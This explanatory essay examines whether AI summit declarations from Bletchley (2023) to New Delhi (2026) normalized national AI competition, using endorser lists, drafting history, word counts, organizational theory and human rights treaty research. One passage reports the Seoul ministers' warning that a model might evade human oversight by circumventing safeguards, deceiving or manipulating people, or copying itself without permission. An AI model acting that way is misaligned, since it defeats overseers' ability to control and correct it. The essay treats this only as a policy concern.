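# Whether AI summit declarations normalized national AI competition

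## The AI summits, their declarations and the dispute about them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. At each of the four summits so far, governments have endorsed a declaration, a written statement of their intentions that is not legally binding.

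Several of the same governments have meanwhile been building national AI programmes meant to outdo their rivals. Observers disagree about whether the declarations made this competition look respectable, kept open a way to limit it later, or made little difference.

### The series from Bletchley to Geneva

The Bletchley summit was small. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second, they agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before release. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and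 China, and the European Union. New Zealand added its name almost a year later.

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the Union endorsed a longer statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the endorsers of each, and both lists include the United States and Britain but not China.

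France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and participants came from more than 100 countries. The version of the summit statement published by Canada's Prime Minister lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as endorsers. The United States and Britain did not endorse it. Four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley declaration are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. A year later, the New Delhi declaration had the longest list of endorsers of any summit. It was also the first since Bletchley to be endorsed by the United States, Britain and China. Russia and Iran, which were on none of the earlier lists, endorsed it as well.

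| Summit | Host | What governments endorsed | Endorsers | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain as co-chair | Seoul Declaration and annex (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Yes, both | Yes, both | No, neither |
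| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet | – | – | – | – |

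Totals for Paris and New Delhi vary with the source and the date. For Paris, the table follows the Canadian list, which matches the 58 countries that The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). Digital Watch's list in *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries, but it includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and mixes the company Hugging Face and several campaign groups with states. The two lists yield 57, 58, 60 or 73, depending on what one counts. The French presidency also said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters.

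The table's New Delhi entries follow the list of 89 names in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. India's technology minister had first announced 88 (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later the total was 91, because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it probably dates from between those two counts. These discrepancies do not affect the entries for the United States, Britain or China.

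### How governments agree a declaration

No organisation runs the summit series, and it has no secretariat or fixed order of hosts. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) described the choice of host as ad hoc. In practice, a government volunteers and the others accept. The Swiss Federal Council (2026) confirmed in January that it meant to hold a summit in Geneva, and left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting. At that meeting, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Switzerland would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The exact dates were announced only in July, in a speech (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

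The host decides much of the agenda, and the summit's name changes with the host. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit. Velasco and colleagues saw advantages in giving hosts this freedom, since heads of government lend their prestige to an event they can shape, but warned that it makes the summits inconsistent. Sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government, do most of the bargaining.

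The European Union's files on Paris record one such negotiation almost day by day. On 19 November 2024 the European Commission told the member states that it intended to take part and endorse the summit's statements. On 2 December they authorised it to negotiate. It brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, took written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). A vote by written procedure closed on 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy attached a note reserving judgement on a public-interest AI platform mentioned in the text, because it had too few details about the platform. All 27 member states, nearly half of the countries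 on the Canadian list, had therefore approved the Union's endorsement four days before the summit opened.

Little changed afterwards. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a version dated 7 February that matches the published statement almost word for word. In the only substantive change, the participants dropped a sentence saying they had worked towards a map of existing AI governance and instead took note of discussions in other forums. The New Delhi wording was settled even earlier. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) dates from 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met, and differs from the final text only in small corrections and a blank for the number of countries. So by the time leaders meet, a government that dislikes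 the wording can do little except decline to sign.

### Why endorsing one creates no legal duty

A treaty binds a state once it formally accepts the treaty's obligations, usually by ratification. Summit declarations have no such step. The Bletchley text has no clause on ratification, entry into force, inspection or penalties, and its verbs, such as "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", express intention. New Zealand was able to join in 2024 by announcing that it was joining.

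The European Union follows different procedures for non-binding statements and treaties. Its officials classed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", a category with a lighter procedure. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a treaty, so the Union needs a formal decision to conclude it. In the Council of the European Union's *Declarations of the European Union* (2025), the Union also addresses how the convention applies to private actors, which matters much more when the answer creates obligations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the New Delhi text as voluntary and non-binding.

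Lawyers call such commitments soft law, meaning written international promises that are not legally binding or are too vague to enforce. In its summary as chair of the Bletchley summit, the UK government reported that several participants had suggested the existing voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course.

Until that happens, a government that endorses a declaration and ignores it breaks no law and risks at most embarrassment, perhaps only a little. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralized oversight of AI in his speech at New Delhi. The United States endorsed the declaration the same week. A note in the Paris text also limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits",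 so it excludes military AI, a large part of what rival powers worry about.

### Frontier AI and national AI competition

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a program built for one job. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models" and added narrower systems with similarly dangerous abilities. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it now, and promises about frontier AI apply to newer and stronger systems without being rewritten.

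National AI competition is state policy meant to put a country ahead of others in AI. A government can subsidize its companies, build or buy computing power, restrict exports of advanced chips to rivals, or loosen rules that slow its own developers. National competition differs from the commercial race between companies, although governments often treat their companies as the means of winning the national race.

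The two sorts of activity take place at the same summits. In Paris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion AI initiative and said that "global leadership is still up for grabs", as Stieffatre reported in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. On the sidelines in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains intended to counter Chinese AI efforts. Nolan, who reported the move, puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at roughly 90%. The actions of those two governments therefore matter more to the competition than the number of endorsers a declaration has.

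### Three meanings of "normalized"

To normalize a practice is to make it seem ordinary and acceptable, so that governments face less political backlash for pursuing it. Saying that the summits normalized national AI competition can mean three separate claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support another.

One claim is that governments wrote approval of competition into the declarations. Readers can check this by looking for passages that praise national advantage or treat rivalry as natural. Omissions are harder to interpret. Dozens of governments must accept each text, and any important one can keep a subject out by refusing to discuss it, so the lack of any mention of an arms race may reflect a veto rather than approval.

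A second claim is that endorsing a declaration made it politically easier for a government to compete. Good evidence would include ministers citing a declaration when defending a subsidy or a looser rule, or domestic critics easing off after their government signed. If signing protects a government from criticism, one that refuses to sign should suffer politically in some visible way. The claim could hold even if the declaration's wording does not favour competition, because language about cooperation may protect a competing government better than open praise of competition would.

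The hardest claim to establish is that the declarations made states compete more than they otherwise would have. Testing it would require a comparison with a world in which the summits never took place, which nobody can observe. Researchers can instead check whether spending and export controls sped up after a summit or were already under way, and compare governments that endorsed the declarations with similar ones that did not. Both methods are weak here. The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, did not endorse the Paris one, and endorsed the New Delhi one. These shifts are hard to use as a test because Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before Paris, and a new administration changes many policies at once. Governments also choose whether to sign, so endorsers and refusers probably differed beforehand. Any verdict on this claim will have to rest on circumstantial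 evidence, and it should allow for the possibility that competition would have been fiercer without the summits.

### The cover, channel and reflection views

Reactions to the New Delhi summit were fairly typical of the disagreement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan he hoped the voluntary commitments companies made there would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that the official outcome left out dangers people had discussed urgently in the corridors, including loss of control. Such reactions reflect three views of what the declarations do.

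One view is that the declarations give states cover to race on AI while appearing to cooperate. Governments satisfy people who want restraint by signing, while their spending on AI satisfies those who want to win.

On the channel view, declarations preserved forums, shared evidence and wording that later limits can build on. Velasco and colleagues make a similar argument, crediting the first two summits with company safety commitments, an international scientific report and new government institutes for testing AI.

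According to the reflection view, declarations recorded what states already wanted and changed little. Governments would have competed about as hard without them, and any future limits would have other causes.

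## What the declarations say, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The claim that governments wrote approval of national competition into the declarations is the easiest of the three claims about normalization to check, because the texts are short. The four summits produced five texts, counting the Seoul leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement separately, with a total of little more than 5,000 words. Governments did not write anything in favour of a race in any of them. Safety did fade in Paris, where commentators often place a move from safety to innovation, but governments had been writing innovation into the texts since Bletchley.

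### Severe risks at Bletchley and Seoul

In the best-known sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, governments warn that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. People might misuse the models, or might lose control of them because the models don't behave as humans want. The signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and concede that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

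The next paragraph is less strict, with the same governments agreeing that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They also deferred twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", first on how a country classifies risks and then on the policies it adopts in response. A government could therefore decide for itself which systems were dangerous and what to do about them, and still comply with the declaration. The qualifiers "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times in total, including in the main promise on frontier AI, where governments resolved to identify the risks, understand them and "as appropriate act".

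The Bletchley declaration probably needed some permissive clauses, because the United States, the European Union and China were all meant to endorse it and would not have accepted a single system of regulation. Still, these clauses date from the first summit, when concern about catastrophic risk was at its height.

At Seoul, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", which gave innovation the same formal rank as safety. Their declaration describes no particular danger. The ministers met the next day, and their statement contains the most detailed safety language of the series, in paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 of the Australian government's copy.

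In paragraph 1.2, ministers accepted that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also agreed to help identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They said an assessor might look at a model's capabilities, limitations and "propensities" (what it tends to do), its resistance to attack, and the wider system into which it might be built.

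The next two paragraphs give examples of severe risk. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers acknowledged that they needed more data on such behaviour and that it was necessary to prevent it.

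The passage still has gaps. The frameworks in paragraph 1.2 cover only "commercially or publicly available" models, so they exclude a model that a company keeps for its own use or builds for a defence ministry. The sentence on outside evaluations is broader and covers any frontier model developed in a signatory's jurisdiction. China endorsed neither Seoul text, so it never agreed to the most exact account of the danger that governments have adopted at a summit.

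### Paris and New Delhi

In Paris, governments listed six priorities. One was to make innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration, "driving industrial recovery and development". A paragraph of about 70 words near the end covers safety. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants agree that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promise more work on transparency and on AI's risks to information integrity. Technology companies commonly use "trust and safety" to mean policing abuse on their platforms, and the promise about information integrity fits that meaning better than it fits the meaning of safety used at Bletchley. The paragraph contains nothing about weapons, loss of control, model testing or thresholds.

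Negotiators weakened the Paris declaration before the leaders arrived. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reported for the news service MLex that an early draft committed participants to "a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. In the final version they only "note" those commitments, and the text no longer mentions the work of the network of AI safety institutes. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened, that already used "note". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that this draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes".

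Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, treats "note" as only slightly stronger than ignoring something and much weaker than endorsing it, in an analysis republished by eTrade for all. That is a fair account of diplomatic usage, but the verb was not new in Paris. Leaders at Seoul had used it nine months earlier for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made by companies. Ministers at Seoul, however, added several paragraphs of their own undertakings, while governments in Paris added almost none.

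Some readers welcomed the change. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, called the summit a missed opportunity but approved of the retreat from a safety rhetoric centred on existential threats. Kurbalija thought that Paris had turned the discussion from speculative dangers to jobs, consumer protection and the public good. The text partly supports this view. The phrase "public interest" occurs five times in the Paris statement and in none of the earlier texts, and governments announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on employment. These measures are modest but more concrete than most of the surrounding text.

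India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final New Delhi text. It lists 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the UN agricultural fund IFAD. That is three more countries than on the Belgrade embassy's list. The text's closest equivalent to a safety section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments recognized the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

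The New Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, about as often, relative to its length, as the Bletchley declaration uses "safety". The earlier declarations use "voluntary" only once, in the Paris text. The verbs also became weaker. Governments "resolve" to do things four times in the Bletchley declaration, while in the New Delhi one they "take note of" things six times, always a charter, platform or handbook connected with the summit. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarizes policy analyst Marília Maciel's view that such phrasing was a retreat from even modest collective ambition.

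The New Delhi declaration's omissions go beyond safety. In Paris, participants reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN-led global dialogue on its governance. Neither is in the New Delhi text, and Maciel thinks sidelining the UN's work could weaken evidence-based cooperation between governments, according to Digital Watch. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls the declaration a bold start with "gaping silences".

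Two American think tanks drew different lessons from the security passage. CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* points out that the declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that safety still had a part in New Delhi, quoting the statement that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational" to trust and to economic and social benefits. Both are correct about the wording. But "security" can mean only protection against hackers, and governments did not define it. They also agreed only that *understanding* the potential security aspects remains important. The declaration mentions none of the dangers that ministers had described at Seoul, even under other names.

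### A count of six words

The table shows how often six words occur in each text, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. It covers the body of each text and excludes titles, headings, footnotes, lists of endorsers and the Seoul annex. Plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation" count, but related words such as "safe" and "innovative" do not. For example, the Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" 18 times in about 1,135 words, a rate of 15.9 per 1,000.

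| Text | Length in words (approx.) | risk | safety | frontier | catastrophic | innovation | investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 8 (7.0) | 1 (0.9) | 2 (1.8) | 1 (0.9) |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 680 | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.8) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 3 (4.4) | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,770 | 22 (12.4) | 20 (11.3) | 13 (7.3) | 0 | 7 (4.0) | 1 (0.6) |
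| Paris statement | 790 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.1) | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) |
| New Delhi declaration | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.4) | 0 |

The word "risk" appears 22 times in the Seoul ministers' statement, once in Paris and not at all in New Delhi, a fall too steep to be an accident of drafting. "Frontier" disappears at Paris and does not return. "Safety" holds steady through Seoul, then halves to four uses in Paris. Even that count overstates the attention to safety, because one use is part of the Bletchley summit's name and another is in praise of what the first two summits achieved.

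The rate of the word "innovation", by contrast, more than doubles between Bletchley and Seoul and then falls slightly. Innovation became more prominent relative to other topics in the Paris and New Delhi declarations because governments had stopped writing about risk.

The counts are so small that one extra "innovation" in the Paris statement would raise its rate by 1.3 and put it above both Seoul texts, so the order of the last four figures in that column means little. The counts also ignore meaning, so they include the "safety" in "social safety nets" in the Seoul ministers' statement. Overlapping groups of governments agreed the two Seoul texts on consecutive days, yet the texts differ by a factor of two on "risk", so a text's length and purpose evidently affect its vocabulary. The drop at Paris is far larger than this twofold difference, and the change in "innovation" after Seoul is far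 smaller.

Kurbalija published his own comparison of summit language soon after Paris. He found that "safety" and "risk" dominated Bletchley and Seoul, while the Paris text emphasized "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". The table supports his finding on risk, and the five uses of "public interest" support his finding on the public good. The contrast with Seoul does not hold for "innovation" or "governance". "Governance" occurs five times in the Paris statement and six times in the shorter Seoul Declaration.

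### When the turn to innovation began

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a significant narrative shift at Paris, away from what it calls an exclusive focus on safety at the two earlier summits. This is a reasonable account of how the French government presented its summit, since it put "action" in the name and Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, but it is wrong about the summit texts. The Seoul ministers had already devoted four numbered paragraphs to innovation, promising, among other things, easier access to AI resources for start-ups and support for the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance.

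*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of AI executives' language that treats the summits as background, puts the start of the change earlier. On its account, governments foreshadowed the change at Seoul by adding innovation to the agenda, then confirmed it in Paris. This is closer to right, but governments at Seoul raised the priority of a goal they had already accepted at Bletchley. The word "innovation" appears in the opening paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, two paragraphs before the first use of "risk", and the "pro-innovation" clause is in the body of the text.

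The Bletchley clause could be read as a concession in a document about danger, which used "risk" nine times for every use of "innovation". The Paris text used "innovation" three times for every use of "risk", which is a good argument for treating Paris as the point at which the emphasis shifted from risk to innovation. But governments had already agreed at Bletchley that safety rules should leave room for innovation, so the shift does not support the story that national ambition overturned an early cooperative consensus.

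Some of the change may also reflect who drafted the declarations. In December 2023, about six weeks after Bletchley, the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, held a ministerial meeting of 29 countries in New Delhi. *AI Safety* (2024) finds that meeting's declaration more pro-innovation than Bletchley's, with a "balanced" tone implying that some compromise on safety might be necessary. So governments meeting in India agreed to such language more than two years before the AI Impact Summit. The head of the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. If the hosts account for much of the difference between the declarations, the sequence from Bletchley to New Delhi is weaker evidence that governments in general changed their minds. But the other governments accepted each text, which limits how much the hosts'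 influence can explain.

### Whether the texts endorse rivalry

None of the five texts contains the words "race", "rival", "competition" or "leadership". CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* describes an emphasis on competition and national sovereignty at the Paris summit, and Hersey wrote that the focus had moved to national competition. Hersey was describing mainly the speeches, investment announcements and companies' remarks. The Paris statement mentions competition between companies only in a call to avoid market concentration, and it mentions other countries only in connection with cooperation or help for poorer ones.

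Governments did endorse some of the tools of competition. The Seoul ministers assumed that governments' role includes prioritizing "financial investment, R&D, and workforce development for AI innovation". The industrial recovery mentioned in Paris is a national aim in most countries, and at New Delhi governments looked forward to faster "local innovation". Any of these phrases would cover a subsidy for a domestic AI company, whether the government paying it wants better hospitals or wants to beat China, and governments did not distinguish between these aims in any of the texts. They therefore approved of industrial policy, but that is much less than approving of rivalry.

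The few uses of "investment" show how attitudes to spending changed. At Bletchley, governments cited "the acceleration of investment in technology" as a reason why understanding the risks was urgent. No other passage in the declarations comes closer to acknowledging a race. At Seoul, they said governments should prioritize investment. In Paris, participants wanted to share knowledge to "foster investments" in sustainable AI systems. Only the Bletchley declaration presented investment as a reason for concern, though three sentences are thin evidence of a shift.

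The Seoul leaders' texts also show a trace of geopolitical alignment. The leaders wanted to promote "democratic values". In the annex, they planned a network of "key partners" in safety science and encouraged "research security", which usually means protecting research from theft and foreign interference. Only ten countries and the European Union endorsed the texts, none of them a rival of the United States. The stated purpose was still to make AI safer, and in the annex the leaders also hoped that countries around the world would share the benefits equitably.

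Evidence that the declarations licensed competition must therefore come from what governments left out or left to each other's discretion. The declarations contain no request that governments spend less, build less or slow down. The known changes to the Paris drafts concern monitoring, safety institutes and a map of existing AI governance, so there is no public sign that any government proposed a limit on competition and had it rejected. It may be that no government proposed one because they all knew it would be rejected.

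Every declaration defers to national choice, in varying words. Governments wrote of "national circumstances" at Bletchley and of applicable domestic frameworks at Seoul. Kurbalija emphasizes the Paris phrase that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", since diplomats more often write "should". But the phrase appears in a clause about principles associated with an earlier pact, and governments did not apply it to AI rules in particular. The New Delhi wording, "respecting national sovereignty", is the most assertive so far. Such a clause matters only if there is a commitment for it to soften. At Bletchley it softened a plan for risk-based policies, while at New Delhi it is attached to a promise to "foster shared understanding", which is too weak for any government to need an exemption. The Bletchley clauses are better evidence for the cover view, because they let a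 government claim to share a serious concern while keeping full control of its response.

Military AI is the largest omission. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses, in line with earlier summits. It was already in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, though Canada published the statement without footnotes. The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no such sentence, and the closest is the Seoul phrase about commercially or publicly available models. Governments seem to have been following an understanding that they wrote down only at the third summit. The Paris statement does not keep to it entirely, because it also calls for respect for humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. The New Delhi text has neither the footnote nor any mention of military uses.

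Restricting the texts to civil uses leaves out military competition, where rivals have most reason to fear each other. This omission holds even where the texts are most specific. When the Seoul ministers warned that AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, they described only non-state actors as users. Governments agreed nothing at any of the four summits about what they themselves might do to one another with frontier AI. The restriction does not amount to approval of military uses, and governments may simply prefer to discuss weapons elsewhere.

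## The case that the declarations gave cover for national competition

Those who think the declarations gave cover for national competition can argue that signing them made it easier for governments to compete, even though none of the declarations praised a race and even if their cooperative language was sincere. The best arguments for this view come from sociologists who studied why schools, hospitals and city councils so often depart from official policy.

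### Ceremony and decoupling

An organization's formal structure includes its departments, job titles, written goals and procedures. Researchers kept finding that employees broke the rules and that many decisions had no effect, although theorists had long assumed that formal structure exists to coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that managers often adopt a formal structure because society regards it as proper. For example, once laws, unions and public opinion treat safety as part of running a responsible business, a company adds safety staff and a safety programme. The company gains legitimacy, which brings resources and improves its chances of survival, whether or not the programme prevents accidents. Meyer and Rowan call the shared beliefs behind such structures myths, and conforming to them is a kind of ceremony.

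Ceremony causes practical problems because the rules are general while the work varies, and because different groups make incompatible demands. A manager could defy the demands, cut the organization off from outsiders, admit that the official structure does not work, or promise to reform it. Each option has a drawback. Promising reform, for instance, concedes that the present structure is inadequate.

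Meyer and Rowan argue that managers can avoid these costs by decoupling, which means separating formal commitments from daily practice. Managers keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals and avoid collecting figures on results, as when hospitals ignore information on cure rates. Inspections would expose the gap between commitments and practice, so managers keep them to a minimum or turn them into another ceremony.

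The argument that the declarations gave cover for national competition does not require diplomats to have been lying or cynical. People inside and outside an organization assume that everyone is acting in good faith and tactfully overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan call this confidence "in no way fraudulent", since people who commit themselves to the ceremony often work hard behind the scenes to make things work.

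Parts of the summit record fit the theory. According to *AI Safety*, France and South Korea signed up to host their own summits after Bletchley so that they would not be left behind. Meyer and Rowan would expect this once governments saw a safety summit as the mark of a serious AI power. In Paris, negotiators kept the praise for earlier summits but dropped a promise to monitor the commitments made there, much as a manager might avoid an inspection. However, governments that had simply lost interest in safety would also have dropped the promise.

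### Talk that makes the opposite action easier

Decoupling explains how a gap between words and deeds can last. For the declarations to have given cover, the words must also have helped the deeds along, and Brunsson's *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) offers a reason why they might. Drawing on studies of Swedish municipalities, he argued that an organization can satisfy outsiders with talk, decisions or products, meaning what it makes or does. When the groups it depends on want incompatible things, its leaders can talk to please one group, decide to please another and act to please a third. Brunsson called this hypocrisy and thought it helped organizations survive.

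One of his examples is a city that could afford only one large building project. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school first and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. They then left it out of the budget, and the only project they carried out the following year was a new town hall. In less than a year, they had supported many projects, nearly all of them only in words or on paper.

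Brunsson's boldest claim is that production in one direction "is facilitated by a compensating ideology in another direction". On this view, people who would normally resist a policy tolerate it from leaders whose stated beliefs oppose it. He suggested that socialist governments often find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages. He also noted that a liberal government carried out Sweden's most extensive nationalization of industry, after 44 years of socialist government. If the same is true of AI, a government that has warned about catastrophic risk could speed up development with less opposition than one that has dismissed the danger. But Brunsson offered the idea only as a possible explanation, and a few Swedish cases do not establish a general rule.

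Brunsson also observed that an organization can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent, because different departments produce the talk and the action. A digital minister can negotiate a summit text in earnest while the trade ministry restricts chip exports and the treasury pays for data centres. Brunsson thought that organizations facing conflicting demands are drawn to problems without solutions, because people can discuss them indefinitely and nobody can insist on solving them. At Bletchley, governments honestly admitted that nobody fully understood what frontier models could do, and this also gave them a subject for years of meetings.

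The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied the idea to states in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). Organized hypocrisy is a gap between what a state says and what it does that lasts because its words and actions satisfy different audiences. Krasner argued that rulers have long endorsed the principle that outsiders should stay out of a state's internal affairs, while powerful states have broken it whenever they saw an advantage. The principle survived repeated violations because rulers found it useful to profess, even though no authority above the states could enforce it. Research on United Nations peacekeeping doctrine in the 1990s found a similar gap between professed norms and practice, although its findings were preliminary.

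Krasner's argument only partly supports the view that the declarations gave cover for national competition. Krasner shows that governments can break a principle for a very long time without giving it up, so embarrassment alone is unlikely to close the gap between summit language and AI policy. But the rulers he describes broke the principle because they had the power and the motive, and they did not need to profess it first.

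### Ritualism

A related idea is ritualism, which means following a procedure after losing sight of its goal or giving up on it. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1938 as one way people respond when they cannot reach the goals their society sets. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite later used the term in a study of nursing-home regulation. For example, staff might complete every care plan on paper while residents' care gets no better.

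Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking applied the idea of ritualism to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states review one another's human rights records. A government can attend, accept recommendations and report back on schedule without intending to change anything. Charlesworth and Larking distinguish ritualism from ritual, because a repeated ceremony can also strengthen people's commitment to its purpose.

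Organized hypocrisy and ritualism fit different summits. At Bletchley, governments expressed serious concern but left themselves free to act as they liked, which is closer to hypocrisy. By New Delhi, they still negotiated and endorsed a text, but it no longer contained the words "risk" or "safety". That looks more like ritualism, since the procedure continued after its original goal was gone. A declaration that does not mention the danger can do little to reassure people who worry about it, so the argument that declarations gave cover is strongest for Bletchley and Seoul and weakest for New Delhi, which attracted the most signatures.

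### The evidence from human rights treaties

Researchers have statistically tested a similar argument about human rights treaties. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) used data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999 to examine whether governments treated their people better after ratifying such treaties. They scored each state's use of murder, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, mainly from the US State Department's annual reports. They also counted how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organizations had members among its citizens.

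They then used an ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes, to estimate how treaties and INGO links were related to repression after allowing for the previous year's repression, national income, trade, population and democracy. States that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive. The coefficient on the number of treaties was −0.069, with a standard error of 0.02, on a scale where higher scores mean less repression. States with more INGO links tended to be less repressive.

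The table shows the estimated probability that an otherwise average state practised "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale. A state has "strong" links if it has more INGO memberships than about three-quarters of the states observed.

| Type of state | INGO links | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |
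| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises" in human rights treaties. Ratifying a treaty gives a government legitimacy and makes it harder for other governments to press for more. The treaties have no means of enforcement, so a repressive government can gain this legitimacy without changing its behaviour. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, but its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Meanwhile, campaigners use the norms in the treaties to embarrass governments, including some that never ratified them.

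The result on treaties is less secure than the result on INGOs. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the treaty coefficient fell by half to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant, while the INGO result held. That model also left out the previous year's repression, which may account for some of the change. Ratification and reported repression both rose over the period, so a shared trend could explain part of the association. For the treaty on racial discrimination alone, the association was not significant even in the original model.

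Closer scrutiny of states after ratification could also have made them look worse. To check, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui compared State Department reports on a random sample of 15 states from before and after they ratified the torture convention. The reports did not become systematically longer or more detailed, though the sample was small. Their follow-up, *Justice Lost* (2007), acknowledges more hopeful work by others, including Beth Simmons's argument that legal commitments matter most in states that have experienced democratic accountability.

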